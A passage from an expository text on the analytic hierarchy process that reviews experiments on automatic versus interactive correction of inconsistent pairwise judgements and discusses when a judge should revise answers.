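If the errors are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed with equal variance, no unbiased method is more accurate on average than the geometric mean, so a calculated repair might improve on the eigenvector but, if unbiased, not on the geometric mean. A repair can help more when most answers are good and a few are badly wrong, because it can reduce the influence of the bad ones, such as the reversed entry for Cairo and Chicago. Finan and Hurley's result is therefore a reason to consider methods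 that resist gross errors, but not a general reason to lower CR. It also assumes that the judge has true preferences to recover.

### Do people prefer the corrected ranking?

In *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, Linares (2009) tested whether correcting people's inconsistent judgements produced a ranking that better represented their preferences. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* (Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues), 18 students ranked cars with the AHP, an algorithm removed the inconsistencies, and the students answered a questionnaire about the new ranking. Most said it did not represent their preferences better. Linares concluded that removing intransitivity may not be worth the effort.

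With 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested only automatic correction, in which the students did not choose the changes. Linares suggested repeating it with Saaty's procedure, where the judge decides what to change.

*Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction* (Antoniades and Ishizaka, 2014) tested interactive correction with 31 participants, and *Are inconsistent decision better?* (Ishizaka and Antoniades) reports the results for 62. Each participant compared five ways of travelling from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport by preference, and five cities by their distance from Portsmouth. If the consistency ratio was above 0.10, a program showed the participant their most inconsistent judgement and invited them to change it, then the next most inconsistent, until the ratio was no longer above 0.10 or they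 had considered every judgement. A separate program corrected the original answers automatically. Participants then chose among the rankings from the original, interactively corrected and automatically corrected judgements without knowing which was which.

| | Original | Interactive | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who preferred this ranking, travel | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| People who preferred this ranking, distances | 12 | 18 | 4 |
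| Average error in a city's weight | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.070 |

For travel, the choices were almost evenly split, so there is no sign that either kind of correction captured preferences better. For distances, few people chose the automatic ranking. More chose the interactive ranking than the original, 18 to 12, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The errors in the last row are averages over the five cities. Automatic correction increased them by about half. It moved the weights closer together, so that Southampton, the nearest city, had an average weight of 0.338, compared with 0.423 from the original answers and a true value of 0.471. Interactive correction made almost no difference.

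Ishizaka and Antoniades also say that the original ranking is closest to the true distances, but their evidence for this is weak. Among the first 31 participants, the original ranking was closest for 20, the interactive one for 9 and the automatic one for 2. But 13 of the 31 had revised nothing, so their original and interactive rankings were identical. If all 13 were counted under the original ranking, then among the other 18 the original was closest for 7, the interactive for 9 and the automatic for 2.

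These experiments give good reason to distrust that form of automatic correction. They are less informative about asking the judge to reconsider, because the revisions changed the average weights so little that participants were often choosing between nearly identical rankings. A second look should help most when someone has made a gross error, and an average over all participants can hide a few such cases.

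Even the rule that opposite entries must be reciprocals is a kind of correction. Linares, Lumbreras and colleagues (2013), in *Questioning reciprocity in pairwise comparisons*, found that people depart substantially from this rule and may prefer results that keep these departures.

### When should a judgement change?

Saaty called forced consistency "an undesirable compulsion" because people who had to be consistent could not change their minds when they saw new evidence. He wanted large inconsistency reduced before any decision, but only through changes that the judge could justify.

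Others take a stricter view. Zhang and colleagues write that weights from a matrix that fails the test cannot be the basis for a decision. *Utility of consistency measure in the analytic hierarchy process* calls the measure essential to the method, partly because it helps researchers detect badly answered questionnaires. Using CR for this is reasonable when nobody can question the respondents again. But a matrix can fail the test and still give the right order, as the matrix for the four chairs did. A strict limit also encourages analysts to use smoothing, which meets the limit without improving anything.

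Comparion's help page gives nearly the opposite advice. It says that high inconsistency is a reason to look at the judgements again, but that the judge should change only those they recorded wrongly or no longer agree with. It accepts a ratio of 20 or 30 per cent in some circumstances. Advice on cycles is often similar. The analyst should find them and show them to the judge, who changes the judgements only if that seems appropriate.

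This advice fits the evidence best, because the right response depends on the cause of the inconsistency, which CR doesn't show. Comparion lists six causes. The most common is a clerical error, which the judge can correct at once. If the items differ by more than the scale allows, the analyst can accept the high ratio. A judge who chose "extreme" for nearly every comparison should reconsider the strengths, and one who was tired or uninterested should answer again. A judge who lacks information needs to get more rather than just change the numbers. If the inconsistency is in the world itself, as in sports results, the judgements should stay as they are.

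Ishizaka and Siraj warn that people may change an answer under pressure from the software and end up with a ranking they don't want. A judge who sees the suggested value and the improved CR may simply agree. The analyst can avoid this by repeating the question without the suggestion, preferably with the two items in the opposite order. In the five-item example, an answer of 1/5, 1/2 or 5 would then be new evidence about which item should come first.
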